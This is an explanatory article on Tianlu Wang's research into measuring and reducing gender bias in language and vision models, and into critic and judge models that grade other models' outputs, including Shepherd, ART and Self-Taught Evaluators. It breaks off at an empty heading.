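# Tianlu Wang's work on gender bias and on AI models that judge other models

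## How Wang measured and removed gender bias

Tianlu Wang is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on gender bias in language and vision systems and on AI models that judge the output of other models. The bias research began at the University of Virginia, where Wang earned a doctorate in 2021 under the computer scientist Vicente Ordonez. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the dissertation as *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Vision and Language Models*. Wang then moved to Facebook AI Research, now Meta's FAIR lab. Wang's homepage, whose newest papers date from 2022, lists the job there as research scientist.

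Wang's work at Meta uses three terms for models. A *critic* writes feedback on an answer, naming errors and suggesting improvements. A *judge* is a language model that reasons in text, then picks the better of two answers or gives a score. A *reward model* is any model whose scores or preferences are used to train another model. The bias papers involve none of these, but they address a problem that automatic graders also have. A system can reach right answers by relying on a cue that should not matter, and its overall accuracy will not reveal this.

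### WinoBias

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," "he" refers to the physician, since an overwhelmed person is the one who hires help. Changing "he" to "she" doesn't change the answer. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), on which Wang was second author, introduced WinoBias, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender.

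The test has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Its stereotypes are based on US Department of Labor statistics. Women made up 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries, so linking "he" to the physician is stereotypical and linking "she" to the physician is anti-stereotypical. In type 1 sentences, like the one above, a system needs knowledge of the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to, because grammar doesn't help. In type 2 sentences, grammar helps as well. For example, in "The secretary phoned the physician and thanked her", "her" cannot be the secretary, because English would then require "herself". A system passes if it does equally well on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types.

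Zhao and colleagues tried three systems: one that followed hand-written rules, one that learned from hand-designed features, and a neural network that was then the best published. All three failed, scoring on average 21.1 points higher on stereotypical sentences. The points are F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed links and false ones. The rule-based system did worst, with 76.7 on stereotypical type 1 sentences and 37.5 on the others.

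The researchers traced the bias to two sources. The first was OntoNotes, the standard training corpus, where more than 80% of the entities mentioned with a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were over twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The second was the neural system's word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An algorithm learns these numbers from the words that appear around each word, and "programmer" tends to lie closer to "man" than to "woman".

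To counter bias in the corpus, the team made a second copy with the genders reversed and trained the systems on both copies. They replaced names with neutral codes and changed "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father", using rules drawn from crowd workers' rewrites. To counter bias in the embeddings, they used vectors already debiased with an earlier method, Hard Debias. On the development half of the data, the neural system's type 1 gap was initially 26.6 points. With names anonymised, debiased embeddings reduced the gap to 7.9 points, gender-swapped text to 5.9, and the two together to 1.1.

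The repair cut the gap on the test half from 27.2 to 2.1. The score on anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 47.7 to 60.3, while the score on stereotypical ones fell from 74.9 to 62.4. The system gained about as many points where the stereotype had misled it as it lost where the stereotype had helped, so its average on type 1 pronouns stayed at 61.3.

Zhao and colleagues noted that WinoBias can prove that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias. Its test sentences are also deliberately hard. When the team reversed the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the neural system lost only half a point, which suggests that it relied on gender mainly when better cues were missing.

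### Leakage and bias amplification

An experimenter can change one pronoun in a sentence and keep everything else the same, but cannot do this with a photograph. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that an image model amplified a 33% skew towards women in cooking scenes to 68%, but their measure required a model that predicts gender along with its other labels. Most vision models don't predict gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, with Wang as first author, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) therefore asked how much information about gender is contained in a model's predictions about other things.

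Their measure is leakage: how accurately a separate classifier, the "attacker", can guess a person's gender from labels or predictions that are not about gender. Suppose that a dataset $D$ pairs each image with task labels $Y_i$, such as the objects in view, and with a gender $g_i$, which the available annotations treat as binary. If $f$ is the attacker, dataset leakage is its share of correct guesses:

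$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(Y_i) = g_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker is given equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score about 50%. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, the attacker scored 67.72%. Some objects, such as plates, appear more often with women.

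Model leakage uses the same calculation with the model's predictions $\hat{Y}_i$ in place of the true labels, and with a newly trained attacker. Comparing the two numbers directly would be misleading, however, because models make mistakes, and even random mistakes blur the link between objects and gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random, an operation written $r(Y_i, a)$, until the labels were only as accurate as the model, with accuracy $a$ measured in F1. Bias amplification is the difference that remains:

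$$\lambda_D(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(r(Y_i,a)) = g_i], \qquad \lambda_M(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(\hat{Y}_i) = g_i]$$

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

An ordinary COCO model that was not trained to predict gender had a gender leakage of 70.46%. The true labels, with errors added to match the model's accuracy, had a leakage of 60.53%, so the model amplified leakage by 9.93 percentage points.

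Balancing the training data did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues discarded images until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, which cut the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156. Label leakage at matched accuracy was then 52.85%, close to chance, but the model's leakage was still 63.22%. Amplification was therefore 63.22 − 52.85 = 10.37 points, slightly more than before. On imSitu, a dataset of people performing actions, it rose from 20.47 to 21.63. Balancing did lower the COCO model's own leakage by about seven points, but the smaller training set lowered its F1 by nearly eleven points.

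The paper's explanation is that people can balance a dataset only for things that have been labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but the cooking scenes often include unlabelled children. A model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then over-predict cooking in pictures of women. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test the children example, but one of their comparisons fits it. When they blacked out every person in the COCO images with a solid box, amplification fell only to 5.29, so the surroundings alone still accounted for a good deal of it.

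The size of $\Delta$ calls for some caution because part of it may come from a difference in the attackers' inputs. The attacker on the model's side received raw numerical scores for every object, while the attacker on the dataset's side received yes-or-no labels, which hold less information. Comparisons between models avoid this problem because the same kind of attacker examined them all.

Since nobody can list every hidden cue, the remedy works on the model's internal representation. A second network tries to guess gender from an intermediate layer $h_i$ of the image model. (The paper calls this network a "critic", but it writes no feedback; "adversary" is the clearer word.) The adversary $c$ learns to guess as well as possible, while the image model $p$ learns to minimise

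$$L_p = \sum_i \left[\, L(p(X_i), Y_i) - w\, L_c(c(h_i), g_i) \,\right]$$

The term $L$ is the ordinary error on the task, $L_c$ is the adversary's error, and the weight $w$ sets how much $L_c$ counts against $L$. The image model is therefore trained both to label objects correctly and to make its adversary fail. This worked best at the last convolutional layer, near the network's output. Wang and colleagues reported that it cut amplification by 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu, while lowering F1 by 1.2 and 2.2 points. Blacking out people lowered the F1 of COCO models by about twelve points and removed less bias. Combining the adversary with balanced data reduced amplification on COCO to 2.51.

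### Hard Debias and the objection to it

Hard Debias, the method behind the repaired embeddings in the WinoBias study, goes back to work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016. It takes ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and finds the main direction $\vec{g}$ that the differences share. From every word that should be neutral it then removes the component along that direction:

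$$\vec{w} \leftarrow \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

Afterwards, "nurse" leans towards neither "she" nor "he" along this line. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the procedure mostly hides the bias. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", even though it may no longer be close to "she", because the subtraction barely changes most distances between words.

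Gonen and Goldberg backed this up by trying to recover the old gender associations from the debiased word vectors. An algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without gender labels, and the clusters matched the original male and female groups with 92.5% accuracy. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original direction of bias 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. They worried that a program screening résumés could learn to favour men even without explicitly gendered words in its input, by generalising from one male-associated term to others.

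### Double-Hard Debias

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, proposed a reason for the failure. Embeddings also encode how often a word occurs, and this can bend the estimated gender direction. To check, the team duplicated the training sentences that contained "boy" and learned the embeddings afresh. The length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, that between "man" and "woman" by only 1.8%, although the meaning of "boy" had not changed at all. Their algorithm therefore removes a frequency direction before it removes gender:

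1. Centre the embeddings by subtracting the average of all word vectors from each one.
2. Compute the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Earlier research had found that the leading ones largely encode frequency.
3. Take the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words. For each candidate direction, remove it from these words, apply Hard Debias, sort the results into two clusters, and record how well the clusters match the original gender labels.
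4. Pick the direction whose removal gives the worst match, and subtract it from the whole vocabulary.
5. Apply Hard Debias to what remains.

For GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the search picked out the second principal component. For another set, word2vec, it picked out the eighth. Wang and colleagues then trained the same neural coreference system on each version of GloVe and ran it on WinoBias, with these F1 scores:

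| Embeddings | Type 1, stereotypical | Type 1, anti-stereotypical | Type 1 gap | Type 2, stereotypical | Type 2, anti-stereotypical | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.7 | 48.2 | 29.0 | 82.7 | 67.5 | 15.2 |
| Hard Debias | 72.3 | 52.7 | 19.7 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 2.3 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 66.0 | 58.3 | 7.7 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 0.9 |

The type 1 gap shrinks from 29.0 to 7.7, but slightly more than half of that comes from the fall on stereotypical sentences, from 77.7 to 66.0. As in the earlier repair, the average hardly moves. The method works better on type 2, where scores rise on both kinds of sentence and the average goes from 75.1 to 85.0. A plausible explanation is that a system with less of the stereotype in its inputs makes more use of grammar when grammar offers a reliable cue, but comes closer to guessing when the only alternative to the stereotype is knowledge of the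 world, which this system largely lacked.

Double-Hard Debias clearly improved on Hard Debias in Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, where 50% means that no gender grouping remains. For the top 100, 500 and 1,000 words of each gender, Hard Debias scored 59.0%, 62.1% and 68.1%, and Double-Hard Debias scored 51.5%, 55.5% and 59.5%. Plain GloVe scored 100% at every size. The low scores for Double-Hard Debias are partly built in, because the algorithm chooses its frequency direction by minimising this same score on 500 words of each gender. WinoBias is more independent evidence because it played no part in that choice.

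Other measures changed less. The association of men's names with career words and women's names with family words had an effect size of 1.81 in plain GloVe, 1.55 after Hard Debias and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias, and it remained statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also did not run the trained classifier, the more demanding half of Gonen and Goldberg's challenge. This omission matters because clustering and classifier tests can give very different results. On Hard Debias vectors made from GloVe, a later replication got 79.0% from clustering and 94.6% from a classifier.

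### Bias without gendered words

That replication comes from Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, which tested whether the hidden bias does any harm once a system uses the vectors, a question the embedding debate had left open. The test contains no gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, and both the job and the adjective are stereotyped as female. If the doctor and the nurse are swapped, "they" refers to the doctor, and the correct answer goes against the stereotype. A system that does better on the first version has linked "nurse" to "beautiful" through an association with women that does not appear in the text.

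With plain GloVe, a newer coreference system showed a gap of 29.0 points on WinoBias and 17.4 on SoWinoBias. Hard Debias cut the WinoBias gap to 7.4 but the SoWinoBias gap only to 14.3. This is roughly what Gonen and Goldberg would have predicted, because removing the gender direction reduces the bias tied to "he" and "she" but leaves the indirect associations largely in place.

Another of Dawkins's results fits their argument less well. INLP repeatedly removes gender information until a simple linear classifier can recover almost none of it (52.9%, near chance). On SoWinoBias its gap was 22.4 points, worse than with no debiasing, so a low recovery score did not guarantee fairer behaviour either. Gender-swapped training text, the other half of the 2018 repair, gave mixed results. It reduced the gap to 6.4 with plain GloVe and to 2.4 with one set of debiased embeddings, but raised it to 27.0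 when combined with Hard Debias. Dawkins did not test Double-Hard Debias, so whether removing word frequency helps with indirect bias remains unknown. Neither the geometry of the vectors nor a good WinoBias score predicted the result, so bias should be measured in the finished system, with more than one test.

### Current language models

These numbers come from systems that used one fixed vector per word, at least in part, and that large language models have since replaced. WinoBias is still in use. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used it to test whether open models' confidence matches their accuracy equally well for male and female pronouns. Gemma-2-9B had the largest difference, with much worse calibration on male pronouns, while Falcon3-7B and the older GPT-J-6B had the smallest. Calibration differs from the gap that Zhao and colleagues measured, because a model's confidence can match its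 accuracy even when its answers follow the stereotype.

The best evidence for models closer to the frontier comes from a related test in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), which examined how ten models assign a gender to stereotyped phrases. It compared how often each model went against the stereotype for masculine and for feminine phrases. The two rates differed significantly for five models, though not all in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned feminine phrases to the opposite gender 31.1% of the time and masculine phrases only 1.3% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went against the stereotype more often for masculine phrases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. Some differences will appear by chance across ten tests, and only those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Small 4 would remain significant under a strict correction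 for this. A model can also have equal rates and still stereotype both genders. GPT-5.5, for example, followed the stereotype roughly nine times in ten for both, which the test counts as symmetrical.

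## Critic models and the faults of automatic graders

Wang's work on gender bias and on AI judges overlaps in a study of image captions. Researchers long graded a machine-written caption by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference caption. These word-overlap metrics miss paraphrases, so newer metrics use a pretrained model. CLIPScore, for example, needs no reference caption because it uses CLIP, a neural network that measures how well a text matches an image. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a metric inherits the gender bias of its model. Wang was the third of five authors.

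### A captioning metric that passes on its bias

The team collected 92,049 images covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. As in WinoBias, the test depends on changing only the gender. For a picture of a male nurse, the good caption is "a man who is a nurse" and the bad caption is "a woman who is a nurse". For each concept $C$ and gender $G$, a metric's accuracy is the share of the $N$ images for which the good caption gets the higher score $S$:

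$$\mathrm{Acc}_{G,C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(c_i^{\text{good}}) > S(c_i^{\text{bad}})\right]$$

CLIPScore was biased on 54.86% of the concepts, meaning that its accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women. For one image of a male nurse, it scored the correct caption 0.670 and the wrong one 0.712. The differences did not always follow stereotypes. CLIPScore was more accurate on images of women than on images of men for necklaces and makeup, but also for guns and cigars.

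None of the five word-overlap metrics was biased on any concept, but the design guarantees this result. The reference caption for the nurse contains the correct answer, "a photo of a man who is a nurse", so the good caption always shares more words with the reference than the bad one does.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the bias spreads to a captioning model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model, FIBER, wrote five captions per image, and training shifted it towards those with higher CLIPScores. On the team's own test set, its average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7. The share of captions with the wrong gender also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%, a small but statistically significant increase. On the COCO photographs, errors rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so this result is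 weak evidence by itself.

The proposed fix is to add CLIPScore to CIDEr, one of the word-overlap metrics. The sum was not biased on any concept, and using it as the reward left the COCO error rate at 1.3%. It also correlated better with human ratings (53.8) than CLIPScore (51.5) or CIDEr (43.9) alone. But the fix works only if someone has already written a reference caption with the right gender. In the nurse example, the good caption scores 4.0 higher on CIDEr and 0.04 lower on CLIPScore, so CIDEr alone determines the ranking.

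Even with a reference caption, a metric may miss gender bias outside such a controlled test. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) changed the gender of the people in the examples they showed to captioning models. The models' gender bias shifted, but CLIPScore and the word-overlap metric BLEU-4 stayed stable, probably because only a word or two of an ordinary caption indicates gender.

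Stronger optimisation can also do more damage than the half-point rise in FIBER's errors suggests. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted an image generator's random starting noise to raise the score a reward model gave the finished picture. The prompts did not specify gender. With CLIP as the reward model, more than 26% of the images first classified as female were then classified as male. With ImageReward, which learned from human preferences, the figure was over 39%.

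### Shepherd, a model that writes critiques

A critic model writes feedback that a person or another model can check and act on, whereas CLIPScore returns only a number. In *Shepherd* (2023), joint first authors Wang and Ping Yu and their colleagues built a critic by tuning LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Most of the training data came from arguments between people online. The team used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 16 subreddits with fairly serious discussions, such as r/AskHistorians and r/AskDocs. They treated a post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer and a reply to that comment as the critique. Since most replies are not critiques, they filtered them in several ways:

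- **Keywords:** they looked for phrases such as "incorrect" and "beg to differ", or "indeed" and "you're right".
- **Edit history:** they also collected replies after which the writer had edited the answer, a sign that the criticism had hit home.
- **Votes:** a reply that called an answer wrong needed a score above 2 and above the answer's own score. If the reply mostly agreed, the thresholds were 10 for the answer and 2 for the reply.

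They kept one critique per post and removed profanity, links and replies that only asked further questions. Votes measure a community's approval, which is only a rough guide to whether a critique is correct. The tone was also harsh, and one training example begins "You are obviously wrong".

Expert annotators wrote the other part of the data, 1,317 critiques, at a quoted price of $8 each. They saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, often written by a larger language model. They named the type of error, such as faulty arithmetic or a missing step, and explained it. Of the examples, 431 came from grade-school mathematics. In all, Shepherd was trained on about 8,000 examples.

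Wang and colleagues compared its critiques with those of three other models on 352 questions. Alpaca is a general instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B. SelFee is another version, tuned on 178,000 examples from ChatGPT to criticise and revise its own answers. The third was ChatGPT itself, in its GPT-3.5 version. GPT-4 and human raters each chose the better of two critiques, and Shepherd won this often:

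| Shepherd against | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

With 352 questions, chance can move a win rate by about five points in either direction. Shepherd clearly beat Alpaca, and it also beat SelFee in the human ratings. It was roughly level with ChatGPT, a good result for so small a model.

Shepherd tied with ChatGPT overall, but the results varied widely between datasets. People preferred Shepherd 66.3% of the time on CritiqueEval, a set of recent Reddit questions, but only 38% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The team chose the Reddit questions because they were too new to be in ChatGPT's training data, but the questions also resemble Shepherd's training data, which may explain part of its lead. Human raters gave Shepherd's critiques the top score more often than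 ChatGPT's, but they also found more wrong verdicts among them. If nobody checks the critic, a detailed and confident explanation of an error that does not exist could make a good answer worse.

### What went wrong when GPT-4 graded the critiques

GPT-4 and the human raters also scored each critique from 1 to 7. A score of 4 or more means that the critique judged the answer correctly, and a lower score means that its verdict was wrong, vague or missing. On this scale GPT-4 and the people disagreed widely:

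| Critic | Average human score | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2.82 | 4.69 |
| SelFee | 3.60 | 5.49 |
| ChatGPT | 4.31 | 6.25 |
| Shepherd | 4.55 | 5.37 |

The human averages in the table are computed from the paper's results for its seven test sets. The paper's printed averages do not match those results, and they put ChatGPT (4.59) ahead of Shepherd (4.41).

Alpaca tended to praise every answer, so its verdicts were mostly wrong, yet GPT-4 gave them an average score in the range for correct ones. GPT-4 also ranked Shepherd below SelFee, which often made general suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty. GPT-4 routinely rewarded such suggestions, while the human raters usually recognized that they were unhelpful.

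Part of the disagreement may come from how the critiques were presented. GPT-4 saw one critique at a time, while the people saw critiques from all the models side by side, which made a weak one easier to spot. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of using an AI grader from the effect of scoring critiques one at a time.

Two individual cases are harder to dismiss. The first involves a math problem in which a football team played 22 games and won 8 more than it lost, so it won 15. The answer under review was 22. A critique called 22 correct and then calculated 14. GPT-4 was given the right answer but still scored the critique 5 out of 7, crediting it with confirming that the answer under review was wrong.

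In the second example, someone asked for papers whose authors share the same full name. The answer listed searches for names like "Frank Frank", which finds people whose first name and surname are the same. Only Shepherd's feedback identified the error, yet GPT-4 gave it a score of 2, compared with 4 for ChatGPT's feedback and 6 for SelFee's. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a "knowledge barrier", meaning that GPT-4 failed to detect the error and so marked down the critic that had. Shepherd's wording probably also lowered its score, since its feedback read as if it came from the person who had asked the question.

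The team recommended using GPT-4 to compare critiques in pairs, where its results were closer to those of people. To choose the final version of Shepherd, they had inspected saved versions by hand on 20 examples, picked the best three and used GPT-4 to select one. Because GPT-4 helped choose the model it later evaluated, its evaluation could be tilted slightly in Shepherd's favour, a problem the human ratings do not have.

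### Single scores or pairs

Later research complicates the advice to grade in pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers that judges had rated lower, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of those based on separate scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the four open-weight judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time, but declared a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons.

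Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found something similar in a study of 29 tasks with two small OpenAI models. The answers in each pair were of similar quality, and the judges' scores for them differed on average by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The judges still picked winners, but when they repeated a comparison, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority choice.

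Single scores are steadier, but they can still be too high. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and had them mark 224 solutions by high-school students. The models were off by at least two points on 26–49% of the solutions. A second human marker checked 50 of the solutions and never differed from the first by that much. Gemini's large errors often came from giving credit for reasoning that was missing or had gaps. The models graded AI-written solutions more accurately, so a judge tested only on AI-written text may look better than it is.

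Pairwise grading therefore seems to pick up small differences, including irrelevant ones, while single scores can miss real faults. The safer method depends on whether the answers differ more in substance or in style.

### Grading without an answer key

The football mistake looks like a fault of older models, but the knowledge barrier has lasted longer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to grade 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell. They had computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. With the answer key, the model graded 99.4% of the answers correctly. Without it, the figure fell to 84.9%, and the model rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. Giving it passages from the scientific literature hardly helped. These questions are especially hard to grade,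 since many require statistics from dozens or hundreds of papers, which no grader could check by reading a few passages.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of the problem, which assumes that a judge without a reference answer must first solve the task itself and then check whether the candidate agrees. If so, the judge's knowledge would limit its grading on tasks with a single right answer. A result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) fits this account. When a model could repair a flawed answer unaided, it preferred the version repaired with user feedback 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% when it needed the feedback to make the repair.

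### ART and the decision to refine

The same limit affects models that check their own work. In self-refinement, a model reviews its answer and rewrites it. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), which Wang co-authored, found that this often fails on problems that need several steps of reasoning. In one example, a shopper with a $43 bill has $4 in rewards and an $8 coupon. The model subtracted only the $8, reviewed its answer of $35 and marked the reasoning correct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, self-refinement lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 73.58% to 70.52%.

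ART, short for "Ask, Refine, and Trust", gives the decisions to smaller models:

1. **Ask.** An "Asker" with 7 or 13 billion parameters lists the smaller questions that a solution should settle and checks whether the answer settles them. If so, the answer stands.
2. **Refine.** If not, the large model rewrites its answer with the help of those questions.
3. **Trust.** A "Truster" with 13 billion parameters compares the original with the rewrite and keeps the better one.

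The Truster learns from pairs of solutions to a problem $x$, one with the correct final answer ($y_j$) and one with a wrong answer ($y_k$). It gives each a score $r$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_j) - r(x, y_k)\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the correct solution's score rises relative to the other's. Many reward models use the same formula to learn from human preferences.

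With the 13-billion-parameter Asker, ChatGPT reached 75.76% on StrategyQA, 5 points better than with self-refinement but only about 2 points better than with its first answers left alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the full method raised ChatGPT from 77.71% to 82.64%. The smaller questions were necessary, because an Asker trained to output only "yes" or "no" to refinement always output "no". Rewriting about a third of the answers gave the best results on GSM8K, and rewriting all of them was worse than rewriting none.

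The Truster raised ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA by only 0.1 points. Shridhar and colleagues explained that it is hard to rank two factual claims without knowing the facts. The Asker had trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong against known solutions, along with the smaller questions from the datasets, while the self-refining models had only a prompt, so its success does not show that small models are better judges in general. The team suggested that language models could generate such training data for tasks that lack it, but did not test this with ART.

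## Training a judge without human preference labels

Shepherd learned partly from critiques that experts wrote, and ART's Asker from answers marked against known solutions. Such data is slow to collect and goes out of date, because a judge trained on verdicts about older models' answers must grade answers from newer and better models. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) tried to train a judge without any human verdicts.

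Judges usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one instruction and a label marking the better one. Normally a person reads both answers and supplies the label. Wang and colleagues instead had a model write one answer that was meant to be worse, so they had the label without anyone comparing the two. A pair made this way is called a *synthetic* preference pair.

### How the training loop works

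Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, a later paper that reuses the method, give an example. A user describes three objects in a line. The table is right of the bag but left of the box, and the bag is right of the box. The user asks whether this is possible. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Answer the instruction.** A model replies that the arrangement is impossible, which is correct. This is the better answer, $y^w$.
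2. **Alter the instruction.** The model writes a similar puzzle with a different meaning. Now the table is right of both the bag and the box, and the bag is left of the box.
3. **Answer the altered instruction.** The new arrangement is possible, in the order bag, box, table. A good answer to the new puzzle is therefore a wrong answer to the user's puzzle, and it becomes the worse answer, $y^l$.
4. **Judge the pair.** The judge sees the user's original puzzle and the two answers in random order. It writes 15 judgments, each with some reasoning and a verdict.
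5. **Keep one correct judgment.** A filter removes every judgment that prefers $y^l$ and picks one of the rest at random. If none is left, it drops the pair.
6. **Retrain.** The seed model, meaning the existing language model from which the judge is trained, learns to reproduce the kept judgments. The result is the next round's judge, and the loop returns to step 4.

Each round retrains the original seed model, not the latest judge. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow with each round, since a better judge should reach a correct verdict on more of the difficult pairs.

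The team also tried a simpler way to get a worse answer, which was to ask the model for one directly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the judge trained this way scored 80.7, compared with 83.8 for the one trained using altered instructions. This is probably because a deliberately bad answer is easy to spot, while the answer to an altered instruction is competent and fluent, so the judge has to check it against what the user asked.

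### What still came from people or another model

People wrote the instructions used in training, although no one labelled the response pairs. The team took 20,582 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, choosing those that called for reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the method also needs a capable seed model that already matches human preferences fairly well. They used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

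The judge also learned partly from another model. Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral, sorted the instructions, wrote both answers in each pair and wrote the judgments for the first round. Llama wrote the judgments from the second round on. When Llama did all the writing and judging itself, the first-round score was 81.4, compared with 83.9 with Mixtral.

The filter in step 5 can't detect wrong or meaningless labels. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers apply the same formula, reach 35%, and differ only in a few words. The judge model still chose one as better, on the ground that it used the "more specific" term "percentage difference".

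Repeated sampling makes such cases hard to weed out. If a judge chose at random between two equally good answers, the chance that at least one of its 15 verdicts matched the label would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{15} \approx 99.997\%$$

If a judge chose at random, the pair would almost always be kept, along with a made-up reason for the verdict. Real judges don't choose at random, but the more judgments they write, the more likely it is that at least one judgment supports the label. Wang and colleagues did not report how many of their pairs were this close.

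### Results on RewardBench

The team ran the same recipe on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, to see what human labels would have achieved. They also listed a conventional reward model from Nvidia, which learned from HelpSteer2 and outputs a score without any written reasoning. All the models in this table started from Llama-3-70B:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
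|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| Conventional reward model, human labels | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

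Five rounds of training raised the score from 75.4 to 88.3, while the judge trained on human labels stopped improving at 87.0. This is a strong result for a method with no labelling cost, but the judge trained on human labels was ahead after one round. The first round produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained and used judgments from Mixtral, so self-training accounts for about a third of the improvement.

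The judge's lead over one trained on human labels comes almost entirely from Chat Hard. On Reasoning, it scored nearly seven points lower, even though all its training instructions were reasoning tasks. The lead on Chat Hard may come partly from the test's design. Chat Hard draws heavily on an older test set, LLMBar, in which many of the worse answers respond to a related but different instruction, and the synthetic pairs contain the same kind of mistake.

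### Smaller gains elsewhere, and position bias

The judge improved much less on two other tests. One of them, MT-Bench, measures how often a judge agrees with people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. Agreement rose from 77.8% to 79.0% in the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth. GPT-4 reached only 79.1%, so disagreement among the people may leave little room for improvement.

The other test used HelpSteer2 pairs that the team had set aside for evaluation. It also measured position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the same two answers appear in the other order. Accuracy averaged over the two orders rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders, rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

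These figures also reveal how often the judge was right in one order but wrong in the other, because that share is twice the gap between the two accuracies:

$$2 \times (65.5 - 56.5) = 18.0\% \text{ before training}, \qquad 2 \times (71.0 - 60.6) = 20.8\% \text{ after}$$

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the judge's output on this test was randomly sampled. Still, training made the judge more accurate but no less sensitive to the order of the answers, even though the better answer came first in half of the training pairs.

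On RewardBench, the fifth-round judge favoured the second of the two answers. It scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when the better answer always came second. Wang and colleagues recommended reporting the average of the two scores.

### EvalPlanner

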